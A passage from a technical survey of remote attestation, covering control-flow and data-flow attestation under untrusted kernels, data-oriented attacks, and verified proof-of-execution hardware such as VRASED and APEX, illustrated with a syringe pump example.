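Recorders are fairly easy to protect on a bare-metal device, which runs a single program directly on the hardware. The TEE can hash the program, lock its code and receive each event straight from it. Under a full operating system, the program depends on the kernel, which controls its memory, saves its registers whenever the program pauses and, on Arm processors, passes on its calls to the TEE. Schemes for larger programs have usually trusted the kernel. Morbitzer, Kopf and Zieris (2022) point out in *GuaranTEE* that ScaRR and ReCFA both trust it, which leaves them open to attack by anyone who controls the operating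 system.

### What a compromised kernel can do

Yadav lists four assumptions of control-flow attestation that a compromised kernel can break. To demonstrate this, Yadav added malicious code to Linux and attacked the syringe pump program during attestation.

| What the kernel does | Assumption it breaks | Effect on the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the program's code writable | The instrumented code stays as the TEE hashed it | The pump dispenses twice the requested dose |
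| Alters the registers it saved during an interrupt or a switch between programs | The program resumes exactly where it stopped | The pump skips the instructions that dispense the drug |
| Edits the log while it is in ordinary memory | Only the instrumentation can write to the log | The pump dispenses a wrong dose, but the log shows the right one |
| Drops or changes the call that commits evidence to the TEE | Evidence reaches the TEE intact | Illegal jumps are missing from the record |

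In each case, the TEE's record showed no sign of the attack.

A verifier would find it hard to catch such a kernel by attesting its control flow too. Yadav estimates that writing a one-megabyte file would add about 415,000 events to the log. Interrupts and other programs also affect the kernel's path unpredictably, so the verifier would struggle to judge whether that path was legitimate.

### Interrupts on microcontrollers

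Altered registers are a danger even without an operating system. When a timer fires or a sensor has a new reading, the processor pauses the program, stores its registers on the stack and runs a short interrupt routine. On a microcontroller, that routine usually has full access to the stack, so a bug in it could alter the saved registers.

*ISC-FLAT* (Joia Neto and De Oliveira Nunes, 2023) showed that an attacker who controls an interrupt routine can make the program resume later in the same basic block. Its instrumentation reports only the start and end of each block, so the log looks as if the whole block had run. On the pump, an interrupt during block E could skip the instruction that turns the motor, and the log would still show a motor step. With carefully timed interrupts, the attacker can also run fragments of other blocks between two reports.

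Earlier schemes assumed that no interrupts would occur, or turned them off. *OAT* suggests instrumenting the interrupt routines as well, but this doesn't show whether the program resumed in the right place. ISC-FLAT leaves interrupts on and puts a dispatcher in the TEE between each interrupt and its routine:

1. Before the attested program starts, the TEE hashes its code, makes it read-only and takes control of the memory protection settings. It also redirects every interrupt to the dispatcher.
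2. When an interrupt arrives, the dispatcher saves the program's registers, makes its part of the stack read-only and closes the log to new entries.
3. The dispatcher then runs the ordinary interrupt routine, which it doesn't trust.
4. When the routine returns, the dispatcher restores the registers, reopens the log and resumes the program. If the routine never returns, the TEE doesn't sign a report.

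An interrupt can interrupt another one, so the TEE keeps a separate set of saved values for each.

On a Cortex-M33 microcontroller running at 110 MHz, the dispatcher increased the delay before an interrupt routine from 29 to 103 processor cycles, which is still less than a microsecond. Returning to the program took 452 cycles instead of 405. Logging one control-flow event took 491 cycles, so logging usually takes much more time than the protection. The table shows how much attestation slowed the syringe pump program.

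| Interrupts per second | Logging only | Logging with protected interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.5% | 20.9% |
| 70,000 | 28.7% | 35.1% |

The program's energy use rose by about half as much as its running time. Each attestation also requires a fixed amount of processing, mostly for cryptography. Finishing a report with a 4-kilobyte log took about 844,000 cycles, or nearly 8 milliseconds.

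Joia Neto and De Oliveira Nunes wrote their own attacks because no public benchmark existed. Attempts to change the dispatcher's return address or the protection settings caused a fault. Redirecting an interrupt routine worked, but the attacker then couldn't resume the attested program or obtain a signed report.

ISC-FLAT's prototype runs on a single core without an operating system. A small real-time operating system could run alongside it, but would have to request every change to memory protection from the TEE. The dispatcher locks the stack but not global variables, so a malicious interrupt routine might still be able to change a variable such as `auth`. Joia Neto and De Oliveira Nunes leave data-only attacks to future work.

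### SULFUR: attestation under an untrusted kernel

Yadav, Salunke and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Bare-Metal User-Space Control-Flow Attestation*, present SULFUR, which aims to protect all four assumptions under a full operating system. It consists of a trusted monitor in the TEE and SulfurOS, a modified version of Linux. The TEE makes sure that the correct kernel boots, and SulfurOS loads no kernel modules afterwards, but an attacker may still exploit a bug and take over the running kernel. Yadav's thesis describes how the parts work together:

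1. **Settings.** The monitor makes the kernel's page tables, which hold the memory permissions, read-only. SulfurOS has no instructions of its own for changing the processor's protection settings. It has to ask the monitor, which refuses any change that would switch off W⊕X or SULFUR's other protections.
2. **Program start.** The monitor records the hash of the attested program's binary. It checks that no page of memory is both writable and executable, including through a second address for the same page.
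3. **S-Vault.** The monitor reserves a region of the program's own memory, the S-Vault, for the log, the saved registers and the arguments of calls to the TEE. As in BLAST, keeping the log outside the TEE avoids frequent switches.
4. **Privileged Access Never.** This Arm feature stops the kernel from reading or writing a user program's memory with ordinary instructions. The kernel sometimes needs to do so, for instance to deliver data from a file, and must then use special instructions. Before each such write, SulfurOS checks that the address is outside the S-Vault. The program's own writes go through a check like BLAST's.
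5. **Privileged Execute Never.** This feature stops the kernel from running code in user memory, where an attacker could otherwise supply the instructions that SulfurOS lacks.
6. **Gates.** Each time the program enters the kernel, an entry gate copies its registers into the S-Vault. An exit gate restores them from there before the program resumes, so tampering with the kernel's own copy has no effect.
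7. **Calls to the TEE.** Before each call, the program sets a bit in the S-Vault, and the TEE clears it after handling the call. If the bit is still set when the program resumes, the kernel has dropped the call.

An attacker who could jump past the address check in step 4 could write to the S-Vault. SulfurOS therefore also uses control-flow integrity, which checks jumps on the device itself. It relies on two more Arm features, one that authenticates return addresses and one that limits where indirect jumps can land. The gates contain no permitted landing points, so an attacker can't jump into the middle of one.

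SULFUR thus needs control-flow integrity in the kernel to attest control flow outside the kernel. This dependence is probably its weakest point, since Ammar and colleagues report that control-flow integrity schemes built on such processor features still have gaps.

Yadav calls attestation robust if the recorded path always matches the path the program took, and sketches a proof that robustness follows from the four assumptions. The proof holds only if SULFUR enforces those assumptions. In Yadav's tests, all four kinds of attack on the pump failed under SulfurOS.

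The evidence covers only the program's own code. When the pump's program makes a system call, asking the kernel to turn the motor, SULFUR doesn't record the kernel's path or check that the motor turned. It relies on the kernel's protections to make sure that system calls run to completion.

SULFUR increased running time by an average of 1.94 per cent on the Embench-IoT benchmarks. This figure excludes the overhead of attestation itself, because it compares BLAST-instrumented programs on SulfurOS with the same programs on ordinary Linux. BLAST alone slowed the programs by 63.6 per cent relative to uninstrumented versions on Linux, and BLAST and SULFUR together slowed them by 66.7 per cent.

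Programs that make many system calls slow down more, because every call passes through the gates. The syringe pump makes more than 6,800 system calls to dispense half a millilitre, and SULFUR added about 9 per cent to its running time. The simplest system call took 4.92 microseconds instead of 0.89, and switching between programs took about twice as long as on Linux. A busy network server would therefore probably slow down by much more than 1.94 per cent.

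The timings also come from a Raspberry Pi 3, whose processor doesn't support Privileged Access Never. Yadav replaced the special memory instructions with ordinary ones for these tests, and developed the full prototype on a software simulator of a newer Arm processor. The published timings may therefore leave out some of the overhead that the protections would add on hardware that supports them.

### GuaranTEE: one enclave checks another

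SGX instead keeps the kernel out of the program's memory. But a recorder in the same enclave as the program is exposed to anyone who hijacks the program. GuaranTEE therefore uses two enclaves. ProveTEE contains the attested program and a small recorder, and VerifyTEE checks the path.

Morbitzer and colleagues designed GuaranTEE for cloud services whose owners trust neither the cloud provider nor their own clients. Their example is a service that signs COVID-19 health certificates. The owner reads the attestation results, so clients can use the service as before.

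1. The compiler makes the program report an ID whenever it enters or leaves a basic block. IDs work better than addresses here because the program's addresses change at each launch. For returns and indirect jumps, the program combines the ID with the distance to the destination, so an unexpected destination produces an unexpected ID.
2. ProveTEE collects the IDs in batches and adds each one to a hash chain. The chain starts from a secret that both enclaves receive and that ProveTEE deletes after the first step. An attacker who later takes over ProveTEE can't rebuild the chain without the illegal jump.
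3. ProveTEE encrypts each batch with a new key and places it in memory that both enclaves can reach. The cloud provider can reach this memory too, but counters in the two enclaves reveal any missing batch.
4. VerifyTEE decrypts the batch, recomputes the chain and compares the path with a CFG that it learned from healthy runs. It also acknowledges batches at regular intervals, and ProveTEE stops the program if the acknowledgements don't arrive.

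Morbitzer and colleagues tested GuaranTEE on Microsoft's Azure cloud. On ten computing benchmarks, it added an average of 225 times the original running time, ranging from 4 to 713 times. On the signing service, the average time per request rose only from 54.8 to 57.3 microseconds, or about 5 per cent, when ProveTEE sent IDs in batches of 10,000. When ProveTEE sent each ID separately and waited for an acknowledgement, it added almost 13 times the original time. The 5 per cent figure also excludes VerifyTEE, which ran in parallel and needed another 28.5 microseconds per request, not counting time spent waiting for batches.

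Morbitzer and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tests to the benchmarks' constant load on the processor, whereas a typical service spends part of its time waiting. The amount of instrumented code probably matters as well. The signing service reported only about 539 IDs per request, which suggests that the cryptographic library, which performs most of the computation, reported few or none. Overhead may therefore be higher for a service that needs all its code attested.

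GuaranTEE can also miss a return to the wrong caller, which C-FLAT would catch, because VerifyTEE checks each edge separately and doesn't keep a shadow stack.

Detection can also come late, because a batch of 10,000 IDs covers about 18 signing requests. A hijacked service could sign false certificates or leak its key before VerifyTEE receives the evidence. The owner would then have to replace the key and revoke certificates. HPCCFA reduces this risk by blocking the enclave's output until the check succeeds.

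Pott and colleagues criticise a two-enclave design of this kind because the attested enclave helps to produce its own trace, which could be a problem if an attacker takes full control of it. In GuaranTEE, the hash chain protects the IDs that ProveTEE has already recorded, but an attacker could refuse to send them, and the owner would then have to treat their absence as a warning. GuaranTEE's learned CFG can also cause false alarms.

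### Confidential virtual machines

In a confidential virtual machine, the guest's kernel is inside the protected area with the program. An attacker who compromises that kernel can break the same four assumptions as on an ordinary machine, and the platform's launch measurement wouldn't reveal the compromise.

Very little work addresses this problem, and no scheme published in 2025 or 2026 appears to attest control flow inside a confidential virtual machine. The closest work protects the code itself. *PS-UIE* (2026), which covers the integrity of user programs' executable files, describes VMPL-KMI, an earlier system for kernel modules. On AMD processors, a guest can run a small trusted component at a higher privilege level than its own kernel. VMPL-KMI uses this component to measure each module as it loads and then prevent changes to its code and read-only data.

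Such a component could help keep instrumented code intact, as SULFUR's monitor does. A control-flow attestation scheme would also have to protect the log, the saved registers and the calls that commit the evidence.

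## Data-only attacks and data-flow attestation

Even a log that no attacker can alter shows only where a program went, not the values it used along the way, so it reveals some data-only attacks and misses others. This ten-line version of the pump's program has three variables worth attacking:

```
1   char  note[16];
2   int   auth  = check_login();
3   int   steps = ordered_dose();
4   char *reply = "done";
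5   read_note(note);               // doesn't check the length
6   if (auth)
7       while (steps > 0) { turn_motor(); steps = steps - 1; }
8   else
9       record_refusal();
10  send(reply);
```

Suppose `auth`, `steps` and `reply` lie just after `note` in memory. An overlong note then overwrites them, and the attacker can write back the old value of any variable they want to keep unchanged.

| What the attacker changes | Effect | Complete path log | What the verifier must know |
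|---|---|---|---|
| `auth`, from 0 to 1 | A stranger gets a dose | Line 6 leads to line 7 instead of line 9 | That the login failed |
| `steps`, from 3 to 300 | The patient gets an overdose | The loop runs 300 times instead of 3 | The ordered dose |
| `reply`, to point at a secret key | The pump sends out the key | Same as in an honest run | No knowledge of the input helps |

For `auth`, the log may already contain the missing information. Geden and Rasmussen's *Hardware-assisted Remote Runtime Attestation for Critical Embedded Systems* gives an example based on a real flaw in remote-login software. A program reads packets in a loop until one passes authentication, then sets a flag, leaves the loop and processes the packet. If an overlong packet sets the flag directly, the program leaves the loop without executing the instruction that sets the flag, which cannot happen in an uncorrupted run.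 But each edge on the path is in the CFG, so a verifier that checks edges one at a time would accept the run.

There is no such clue when the path stays the same. In *Data-Oriented Programming*, Hu, Shinde and colleagues describe a well-known attack of this kind on an FTP server. The server briefly takes on administrator privileges, then gives them up by switching to the user's stored ID number. If an attacker changes that number to 0, the administrator's ID, the server keeps the privileges while running the same instructions as usual. Altering a machine learning model's weights could likewise change its output without changing the path. Dessouky and colleagues, who designed LO-FAT, called attacks that leave the path unchanged an open research problem.

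### Data-oriented programming

A data-only attack can be as simple as flipping one bit of a variable, as *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks* notes. Hu and colleagues showed that it can also be far more powerful. With a single memory bug, an attacker may be able to make a program perform arbitrary computations without leaving its CFG. They call the technique data-oriented programming. This loop, adapted from their example of a file server, shows how it works:

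```
while (limit > 0) {
    read_message(buf);             // the overflow
    if (*kind == TEXT)  *size = *(srv->max);
    else                srv->total = srv->total + *size;
    limit = limit - 1;
}
```

The server normally uses the addition to count the bytes it has received. But the overflow lets the attacker change the pointers `size` and `srv`, so the same statement can add any two numbers in memory. The line above it can copy a value between memory locations the attacker chooses. Such statements are the attacker's gadgets, and unlike return-oriented gadgets, they run in their normal place in the program.

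The loop lets the attacker combine gadgets. In each round, the attacker sends a new message that redirects the pointers, selects a gadget through `kind` and keeps `limit` above zero. In the original example, two rounds are enough to add a number to one item in a linked list and move to the next.

Hu and colleagues prove that such a loop can perform any computation with only three kinds of gadget, which copy a value, follow a pointer and add. With these, the attacker can simulate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any algorithm. The attacker stores the machine's tape, current state and table of rules as data. At each step, the gadgets use the current state and symbol to calculate the right rule's position in the table, then carry out that rule.

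In nine real programs, the researchers found 7,518 gadgets and 5,052 loops that might connect them, although only 1,443 of the loops contained a gadget. An attacker could reach 1,273 of the gadgets through known bugs. Eight programs had the gadgets needed for arbitrary computation, and the researchers confirmed that such attacks were possible in two. They built three complete exploits, partly by hand. One turned a server into a bot that took commands from the attacker. Another changed the permissions of read-only memory, which would also threaten an attestation scheme that relies on its inserted code staying read-only.

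*DIAT* (Abera, Bahmani and colleagues, 2019) argues that a path record can expose data-oriented programming because the attack has to run a loop unusually often, but the verifier must know how many iterations are normal. One of Hu and colleagues' exploits interacted with the server more than 700 times, which might be hard to distinguish from a busy client's traffic.

### OAT's critical variables

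*OAT* supplements its branch trace with a check on selected data. The compiler selects every variable that decides a branch or a loop, which covers `auth` and `steps`. The programmer has to mark other important variables, such as `reply`. The compiler then adds any pointers to the selected variables and any variables that influence their values, and repeats this until it finds no more.

Inserted code reports each legitimate write and each read of these variables to the TEE. An attack on `steps` would proceed as follows:

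1. Line 3 sets `steps` to 3, and the TEE stores a copy of this value.
2. The overflow in line 5 changes `steps` to 300. The TEE receives no report, because line 5 isn't supposed to write to `steps`.
3. Line 7 reads `steps`. The TEE compares 300 with its copy, finds a mismatch and records a violation.

The signed report contains only the result of these checks, which keeps it short and the data private.

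The check could miss the corruption if the programmer had also marked `note` as critical. Line 5 would then report its writes, and the TEE might accept 300 as a new legitimate value of `steps`. OAT prevents this by tracking the bounds of critical arrays and ignoring any part of a write outside them.

Earlier defences checked whether each instruction was allowed to access a given address, so they had to instrument every memory write and sometimes every read. OAT instruments only the instructions that are supposed to use a critical variable.

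| Program | Instrumented instructions in OAT | Instrumented instructions when checking by address | Reads and writes reported during one operation | Slowdown, including control flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syringe pump | 56 | 140 | 2 | 1.9% |
| House alarm | 37 | 388 | 91 | 1.6% |
| Movement controller | 57 | 842 | 100 | 1.3% |
| Rover controller | 20 | 45 | 33 | 4.5% |
| Light controller | 41 | 131 | 2,420 | 4.4% |

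OAT instruments 74 per cent fewer instructions on average than the older method, but the time saved is unclear because *OAT* gives no running times for that method. The syringe pump's low overhead is also weak evidence that checking data is fast, since its operation reported only two reads or writes. The TEE takes about 11 microseconds to record a write and 2 to check a read, plus 45 for each switch into the TEE and back. A program that read critical variables a million times would therefore spend about 47 seconds on these checks.

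To test detection, the researchers planted bugs in the programs and exploited them. OAT flagged the corrupted critical variables, but the exploits were simple ones that the researchers had written themselves.

### Watching memory in hardware

LiteHAX, by Dessouky, Abera and colleagues (2018), records control flow and memory accesses in hardware attached to a RISC-V processor. Geden and Rasmussen explain that it sends the verifier a stream of branch bits and a hash of the program's loads and stores. The verifier uses the bits to follow the program's path, works out which loads and stores should have occurred, and hashes them for comparison. If an attacker redirects `reply`, the branch bits stay the same, but the hash changes because the program reads from the secret key's address.

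Geden and Rasmussen object that LiteHAX has to be built into the processor and needs continuous communication with the verifier. They propose a separate module that connects to an existing device's system bus, the wires that carry addresses and data between the processor and memory:

1. The verifier analyses the program and loads a model of it into the module. The model is a graph of the permitted jumps, calls and returns, and it marks each instruction that reads or writes a selected variable.
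2. As the program runs, the module follows the graph and checks returns against a shadow stack.
3. When the program writes to a selected variable, the module stores the value. For an array, it stores a short digest instead.
4. When the program reads the variable, the module compares the value on the bus with the stored one.
5. On request, the module signs the verifier's nonce and two flags, one for control-flow violations and one for corrupted data. It also reports the last instruction and variable used before a violation.

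The report stays the same size however long the program runs, because the module sends no log.

The design supports only single-threaded programs without recursion or indirect jumps, and it can't check data inside dynamically loaded libraries. The program must also read each array in full and in the order it wrote it, or the digests won't match. This rules out much ordinary code, such as a table lookup. The module has to monitor every access, but processor caches and on-chip memory can keep accesses off an external bus.

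Geden and Rasmussen estimated the module's storage needs but did not measure its speed or chip area. They analysed firmware with 2,763 instructions and found the module would need space for fewer than 30 variables. By their formula, the model would have up to about 1,350 edges, or roughly one for every two instructions.

*DIALED* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and Tsudik, 2021) compared the measured overheads of several other designs with the MSP430, a very small microcontroller.

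| Hardware | Lookup tables | Registers | Checks data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP430 microcontroller | 1,904 | 691 | – |
| ATRIUM | 10,640 | 15,960 | No |
| LO-FAT | 3,192 | 4,256 | No |
| LiteHAX | 1,596 | 2,128 | Yes |
| DIALED | 302 | 44 | Yes |

LiteHAX would nearly double the MSP430's logic and quadruple its registers. The figures for ATRIUM, LO-FAT and LiteHAX are probably rounded, since each is an exact whole percentage of the capacity of the Zynq-7020, a common programmable chip. Still, the gap between these designs and DIALED is too large to be due to rounding.

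### DIALED: replaying the operation from its inputs

DIALED needs little hardware because the device logs its control flow and every input to an operation, and the verifier re-executes the operation from these logs. DIALED uses only the hardware of APEX, an architecture that proves that a piece of code ran in full and produced a given output, which in this case is the log.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues define an input as any value that the operation reads from outside its own part of the stack, including sensor readings, network messages and global variables. Local variables don't count because the verifier can recompute them. Inserted code records the operation's arguments at the start, then checks the address of every later read and logs the value if it comes from outside that part of the stack. The code also checks all writes and stops the program if one would overwrite the log.

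The following example simplifies one from the paper. The variable `port` determines which output the device switches on, and 1 is the pump.

```
int port = 1;
int settings[8];

inject(value, index):
    settings[index] = value
    dose = dose_from(settings)
    if dose < 10: switch on the output in port for that dose
```

The eight settings have indexes 0 to 7, but the function doesn't check the index. If `port` comes right after the settings in memory, an attacker who calls `inject(0, 8)` changes `port` to 0, so the device switches nothing on and the patient gets no medicine. The program takes the same path as for a normal injection.

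| Step | What the device logs | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|---|
| The function starts | `value` = 0, `index` = 8 | It begins with the same arguments |
| It writes the setting | No input | The write misses `settings` and lands on `port` |
| It calculates the dose | The settings it reads | The dose is below 10, as expected |
| It tests the dose | The destination of the branch | The branch is legal and matches the dose |
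| It reads `port` | 0 | The value comes from the bad write |

The same approach would expose all three attacks on the ten-line program. When copying the logged note into `note`, the verifier would detect that the seventeenth byte falls outside the array, provided it checks each array's bounds. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe the log in detail but don't explain how the verifier distinguishes bad writes from good ones. Their tests cover only the overhead on the device.

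The DIALED evaluation covered a syringe pump, a fire sensor and an ultrasonic distance sensor. DIALED increased code size and running time by 1 to 20 per cent compared with Tiny-CFA, the scheme that supplies its control-flow log. Tiny-CFA accounts for most of the total overhead. Logging inputs made the logs slightly larger, but they still fitted into the device's data memory, typically 4 to 16 kilobytes on such microcontrollers.

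Re-execution doesn't show whether the inputs were correct. If other code had changed `port` to 0 before the operation began, the log would contain 0 as an ordinary input and the verifier would find no bad write. It would detect the error only if it also checked that `port` was 1.

### DIAT: attesting only the relevant modules

DIAT applies to devices that have to check one another, such as drones flying in formation. A drone that receives another's position needs to know that the sender calculated it correctly, but neither has the computing power to attest all of the other's software.

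The drones' software consists of isolated modules that exchange messages through a central service. DIAT extends this service to track which modules contribute to the requested data, and records control flow only in those modules. It also discards messages already in the service's queues, because the modules produced them before recording began. The sender signs the data together with the control-flow records, and the receiver checks the records before using the data.

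Each record counts how often the module followed each edge but doesn't keep the full order. For a GPS position, the module followed edges 22,249 times. Logging every step would take 178 kilobytes, but only 173 edges were distinct, so the counts fit into 2.8 kilobytes. The record is protected by a hash that gives the same result for the same counts, whatever order the edges came in.

Attesting the GPS module on a drone's flight controller took 835 milliseconds, while attesting all 13 modules that ran in the same period would have taken nearly 40 seconds. The saving depends on the data. A gyroscope reading involved two of eight modules and 20 per cent of the executed edges, but a battery reading involved 12 of 13 modules and 98 per cent of the edges.

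Most of the 835 milliseconds comes from the hash, which takes 37 microseconds per edge. The receiver needs another 849 milliseconds to check the record. If both delays occur before the receiver can use the position, a drone flying at 10 metres per second will have moved about 17 metres. Abera and colleagues nevertheless demonstrated several drones flying in formation with DIAT. The controller lacked the hardware to isolate its modules, so the timings exclude any delay that isolation would add.

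DIAT, which Abera and colleagues call data integrity attestation, infers that data is sound from the execution paths of the modules that handled it, without checking the data's values. They acknowledge that it can't detect an attack that changes a variable in a calculation without affecting the path. An attacker could therefore shift a drone's reported position, and the receiver would accept it.

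### Choosing variables or logging every input

Data-flow attestation has received much less attention than control-flow attestation. In a 2025 conference review, Ammar and colleagues cite eleven papers when introducing control-flow attestation and three when introducing data-flow attestation. The main design choice is whether to protect selected variables, as OAT does, or log every input, as DIALED does.

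De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues object that OAT relies on programmers to identify the critical variables, although programmers' mistakes cause most of the bugs that attackers exploit. This criticism is fair for `reply`, which OAT protects only if someone marks it, but not for `auth` or `steps`, which the compiler finds automatically. *OAT* argues that this automatic selection is also enough to detect data-oriented programming, because those attacks must corrupt variables that control branches and loops. The greatest risk is therefore a simple attack on an unmarked value, such as the FTP server's user ID.

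Logging every input avoids this risk, but the log grows with the amount of data. A black-and-white camera image of 640 by 480 pixels takes up 307,200 bytes, about 20 times the memory of the largest devices that DIALED targets. DIALED logs a value every time the program reads it from outside the stack, so a filter that reads nine pixels to calculate each new one would produce about 2.8 megabytes of log for a single image. The log may also contain private information, such as a patient's readings, which OAT would keep on the device.

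In return, DIALED's log lets the verifier apply a stricter check afterwards and trace a corrupted value to the instruction that wrote it. OAT's data check is effectively a local security policy whose result the TEE signs, and Ammar and colleagues report that such policies are hard to write without gaps. If the policy misses an attack, OAT's attestation report contains no data values that the verifier could examine later.

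OAT is better than DIALED at detecting corruption between operations because it checks critical variables throughout the program, not only during an attested operation. If `port` were a critical variable, OAT would detect that other code had corrupted it before the injection began, whereas DIALED would log the corrupted value as an input.

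## Proofs of execution on microcontrollers

DIALED's log is trustworthy only because APEX, the hardware beneath it, ties the log to a complete run of the right code. Researchers call this guarantee a proof of execution. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, define it precisely. The verifier names some code, the memory range that should hold it and a range for its output, and sends a fresh challenge. A valid proof shows that:

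- the named code was in that range and didn't change while it ran;
- the processor ran it from its first instruction to its last, without interruption, after the verifier issued the challenge;
- the output came from that run, and nothing altered it afterwards.

The formal definition is a game in which the attacker controls all the ordinary software on the prover and can run the code and request proofs at will. The attacker wins by getting the verifier to accept a proof when the code didn't run in full between the challenge and the reply, or when it produced a different output. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

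Suppose a hospital wants to know how much of a drug is left in a pump. The pump has a short function, `read_level`, that reads a sensor and writes the level to memory.

| Evidence | What the hospital learns | What malware could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Code hash | `read_level` is in memory | Never run it, and report an invented level |
| Path log | The path the processor took | Change the level afterwards, unless the report also covers the output |
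| Proof of execution | `read_level` ran in full and produced this level | Exploit a bug inside `read_level` |

To check a proof of execution, the hospital needs to know the code but not which paths through it are legitimate. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues believe control-flow attestation could also provide such proofs, but its recording hardware would cost more than the smallest microcontrollers.

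### VRASED: guarding the attestation code

APEX builds on VRASED, an attestation design for very small chips such as the MSP430. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) presents VRASED as a hybrid in which software computes the report and a small hardware monitor protects that software. The chip's read-only memory holds the attestation routine and a secret key shared with the verifier.

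1. Ordinary software on the device copies the verifier's challenge to a fixed place in memory and calls the routine.
2. The routine derives a one-time key from the secret key and the challenge.
3. It uses the one-time key to compute an HMAC, a hash that only someone with the key can produce, over the attested memory.
4. It writes the result over the challenge and returns to the ordinary software, which sends the result to the verifier.

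The HMAC serves the same purpose as a signature here. Malware can skip the call to the routine, but it can't forge the result without the key.

The monitor watches seven of the processor's signals. These include the program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction, and the addresses of memory reads and writes. They also show interrupts and direct memory access (DMA), through which peripherals use memory without involving the processor. If anything breaks the monitor's rules, it resets the chip before the next instruction. Being able to trigger a reset gives malware no new power, since it could crash the chip anyway.

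The monitor and the routine provide seven properties. Only the routine can read the key. Neither the routine nor a reset leaves traces of the key where other software could find them. The routine computes the right function, nobody can modify it, nothing can interrupt it, and the processor always runs it from the first instruction to the last. Without this final property, an attacker could jump into the middle of the routine and use its instructions as gadgets with access to the key.

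De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues write the rules in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with statements about time. This is the rule for reading the key:

`G { ¬(PC ∈ CR) ∧ R_en ∧ (D_addr ∈ KR) → reset }`

PC is the program counter, CR is the address range of the routine, and KR is the address range of the key. R_en is true when the processor is reading from memory, and D_addr is the address it is reading. G means "at every moment". Under this rule, the chip resets whenever an instruction outside the routine reads from the key's memory. A separate rule stops peripherals from reading the key through DMA.

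### From ten rules to one proof

Chips have too many possible states for a program to check a whole system like this directly, so the researchers divided the proof into parts:

1. **Model checking.** They designed each part of the monitor as a machine with a few states. The part that guards the key has only two, "run" and "reset". A program called NuSMV explored every reachable state and confirmed that none broke a rule. It then checked the complete monitor against all ten rules, which took 0.28 seconds on a desktop computer.
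2. **Verified software.** The HMAC code came from HACL\*, a cryptographic library whose developers had already proved it correct. The researchers translated that guarantee into temporal logic by hand.
3. **Theorem proving.** Another program, Spot, checked that the rules, the HMAC guarantee and a model of the chip together imply the properties of the whole system. One of these is that the report reflects the attested memory exactly as it was when the routine started.
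4. **Reduction.** A written proof shows that anyone who could forge a report could also forge an HMAC, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

The third part rules out, for example, malware that moves around in memory to avoid the hash. One rule stops the processor from leaving the routine early, another lets the routine write only to its own working memory and the place for the result, and another forbids DMA while the routine runs. In the model, only the processor and DMA can write to memory, so these rules keep the attested memory from changing during the computation.

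The proof assumes that the processor's signals are correct, for example that the program counter always holds the address of the current instruction. It also assumes that nobody physically attacks the chip and that the compiler preserves the meaning of the HMAC code, since no verified compiler existed for the MSP430.

Even so, the work exposed a flaw in SMART, the hybrid design that El Defrawy and colleagues published in 2012. SMART relied on interrupts stopping as soon as software disables them, but they stop only after a short delay, during which an interrupt could expose the secret key.

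### APEX: a flag that software can't set

VRASED proves that code is in memory, but not that it ran. The earlier SMART design was meant to prove both by attesting the code and then jumping to its first instruction, but this proves only that the code started. APEX (called VAPE in the 2019 paper) runs the code first and then attests it together with a record of the run.

The record centres on a one-bit flag called EXEC. It is in a small metadata area, along with the challenge and the boundaries of the code and output. Software can read EXEC, but only the APEX hardware can change it. The hardware sets EXEC to 1 when the processor reaches the first instruction of the code. It clears the flag if any of these events occurs before the report is complete:

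- The processor enters the code anywhere but at the first instruction, or leaves it anywhere but at the last.
- An interrupt or any DMA activity occurs while the code is running.
- Anything writes to the code.
- Anything other than the code writes to the output.
- Anything changes the challenge or the boundaries.
- The chip resets.

Once the flag is 0, the only way to set it to 1 again is to restart the code from the beginning. After the run, VRASED's unmodified routine computes the report:

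`report = HMAC(KDF(K, challenge), code, output, metadata)`

KDF derives the one-time key from the secret key K. The verifier repeats the HMAC computation with the code it expected, the output it received, and metadata in which EXEC is 1. If the two results differ, the verifier rejects the proof.

In the following example, the pump has 12 millilitres left and malware wants to report 42.

| Step | Honest run | EXEC | Interrupted run | EXEC |
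|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software stores the challenge and boundaries | As requested | 0 | As requested | 0 |
| The processor reaches the first instruction | `read_level` starts | 1 | `read_level` starts | 1 |
| The function reads the sensor | It gets 12 | 1 | It gets 12, then a timer interrupt occurs | 0 |
| Before the function continues | Nothing happens | 1 | Malware changes the stored reading to 42 | 0 |
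| The function writes its output and ends | Output is 12 | 1 | Output is 42 | 0 |
| The routine computes the report | It covers 12 and EXEC = 1 | 1 | It covers 42 and EXEC = 0 | 0 |
| The hospital checks the report | It matches, so the hospital accepts 12 | | It doesn't match, so the hospital rejects 42 | |

Overwriting the output after the function has finished also clears EXEC, so the malware gains nothing by waiting. If it runs the function without interference in advance and requests only the report once a challenge arrives, the proof still fails, because storing the new challenge clears the flag. The hospital can't tell from a rejected proof whether an attack or a harmless timer caused it, but the pump can try again.

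De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues proved APEX secure in the same way as VRASED. APEX's ten additional rules raised the checking time to about three minutes. APEX doesn't slow the code down, but computing a report over 8 kilobytes takes about 0.9 seconds at 8 MHz. The code can't modify itself, and the attested range must contain every function it calls, including library functions.

The researchers tested APEX on a fire sensor, which needed about 30 extra lines of C. One function reads the temperature and humidity, and another sounds a buzzer for two seconds. A proof shows that the software read the right input, but it doesn't show that the room was that hot. Someone could hold a lighter to the sensor or cut the buzzer's wire, and the proof would still be valid, so the researchers' description of such devices as sensors and actuators that "cannot lie" is too strong.

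### Allowing interrupts

As with RAP-Track, the ban on interrupts matters for a pump with an alarm button. If someone presses the button while `read_level` is running, the pump loses only the proof and can start again. But an interrupt while VRASED's routine is computing the report resets the whole chip. Software has to disable interrupts first, so the pump cannot respond to the button for up to 0.9 seconds.

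APEX can't simply permit interrupts during the function, because an interrupt routine could change the function's data or make it resume at the wrong instruction. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues suggest permitting interrupts if the report also covers the interrupt routines' code and the routines stay unchanged until the report is complete. The verifier could then inspect the routines for malicious behaviour.

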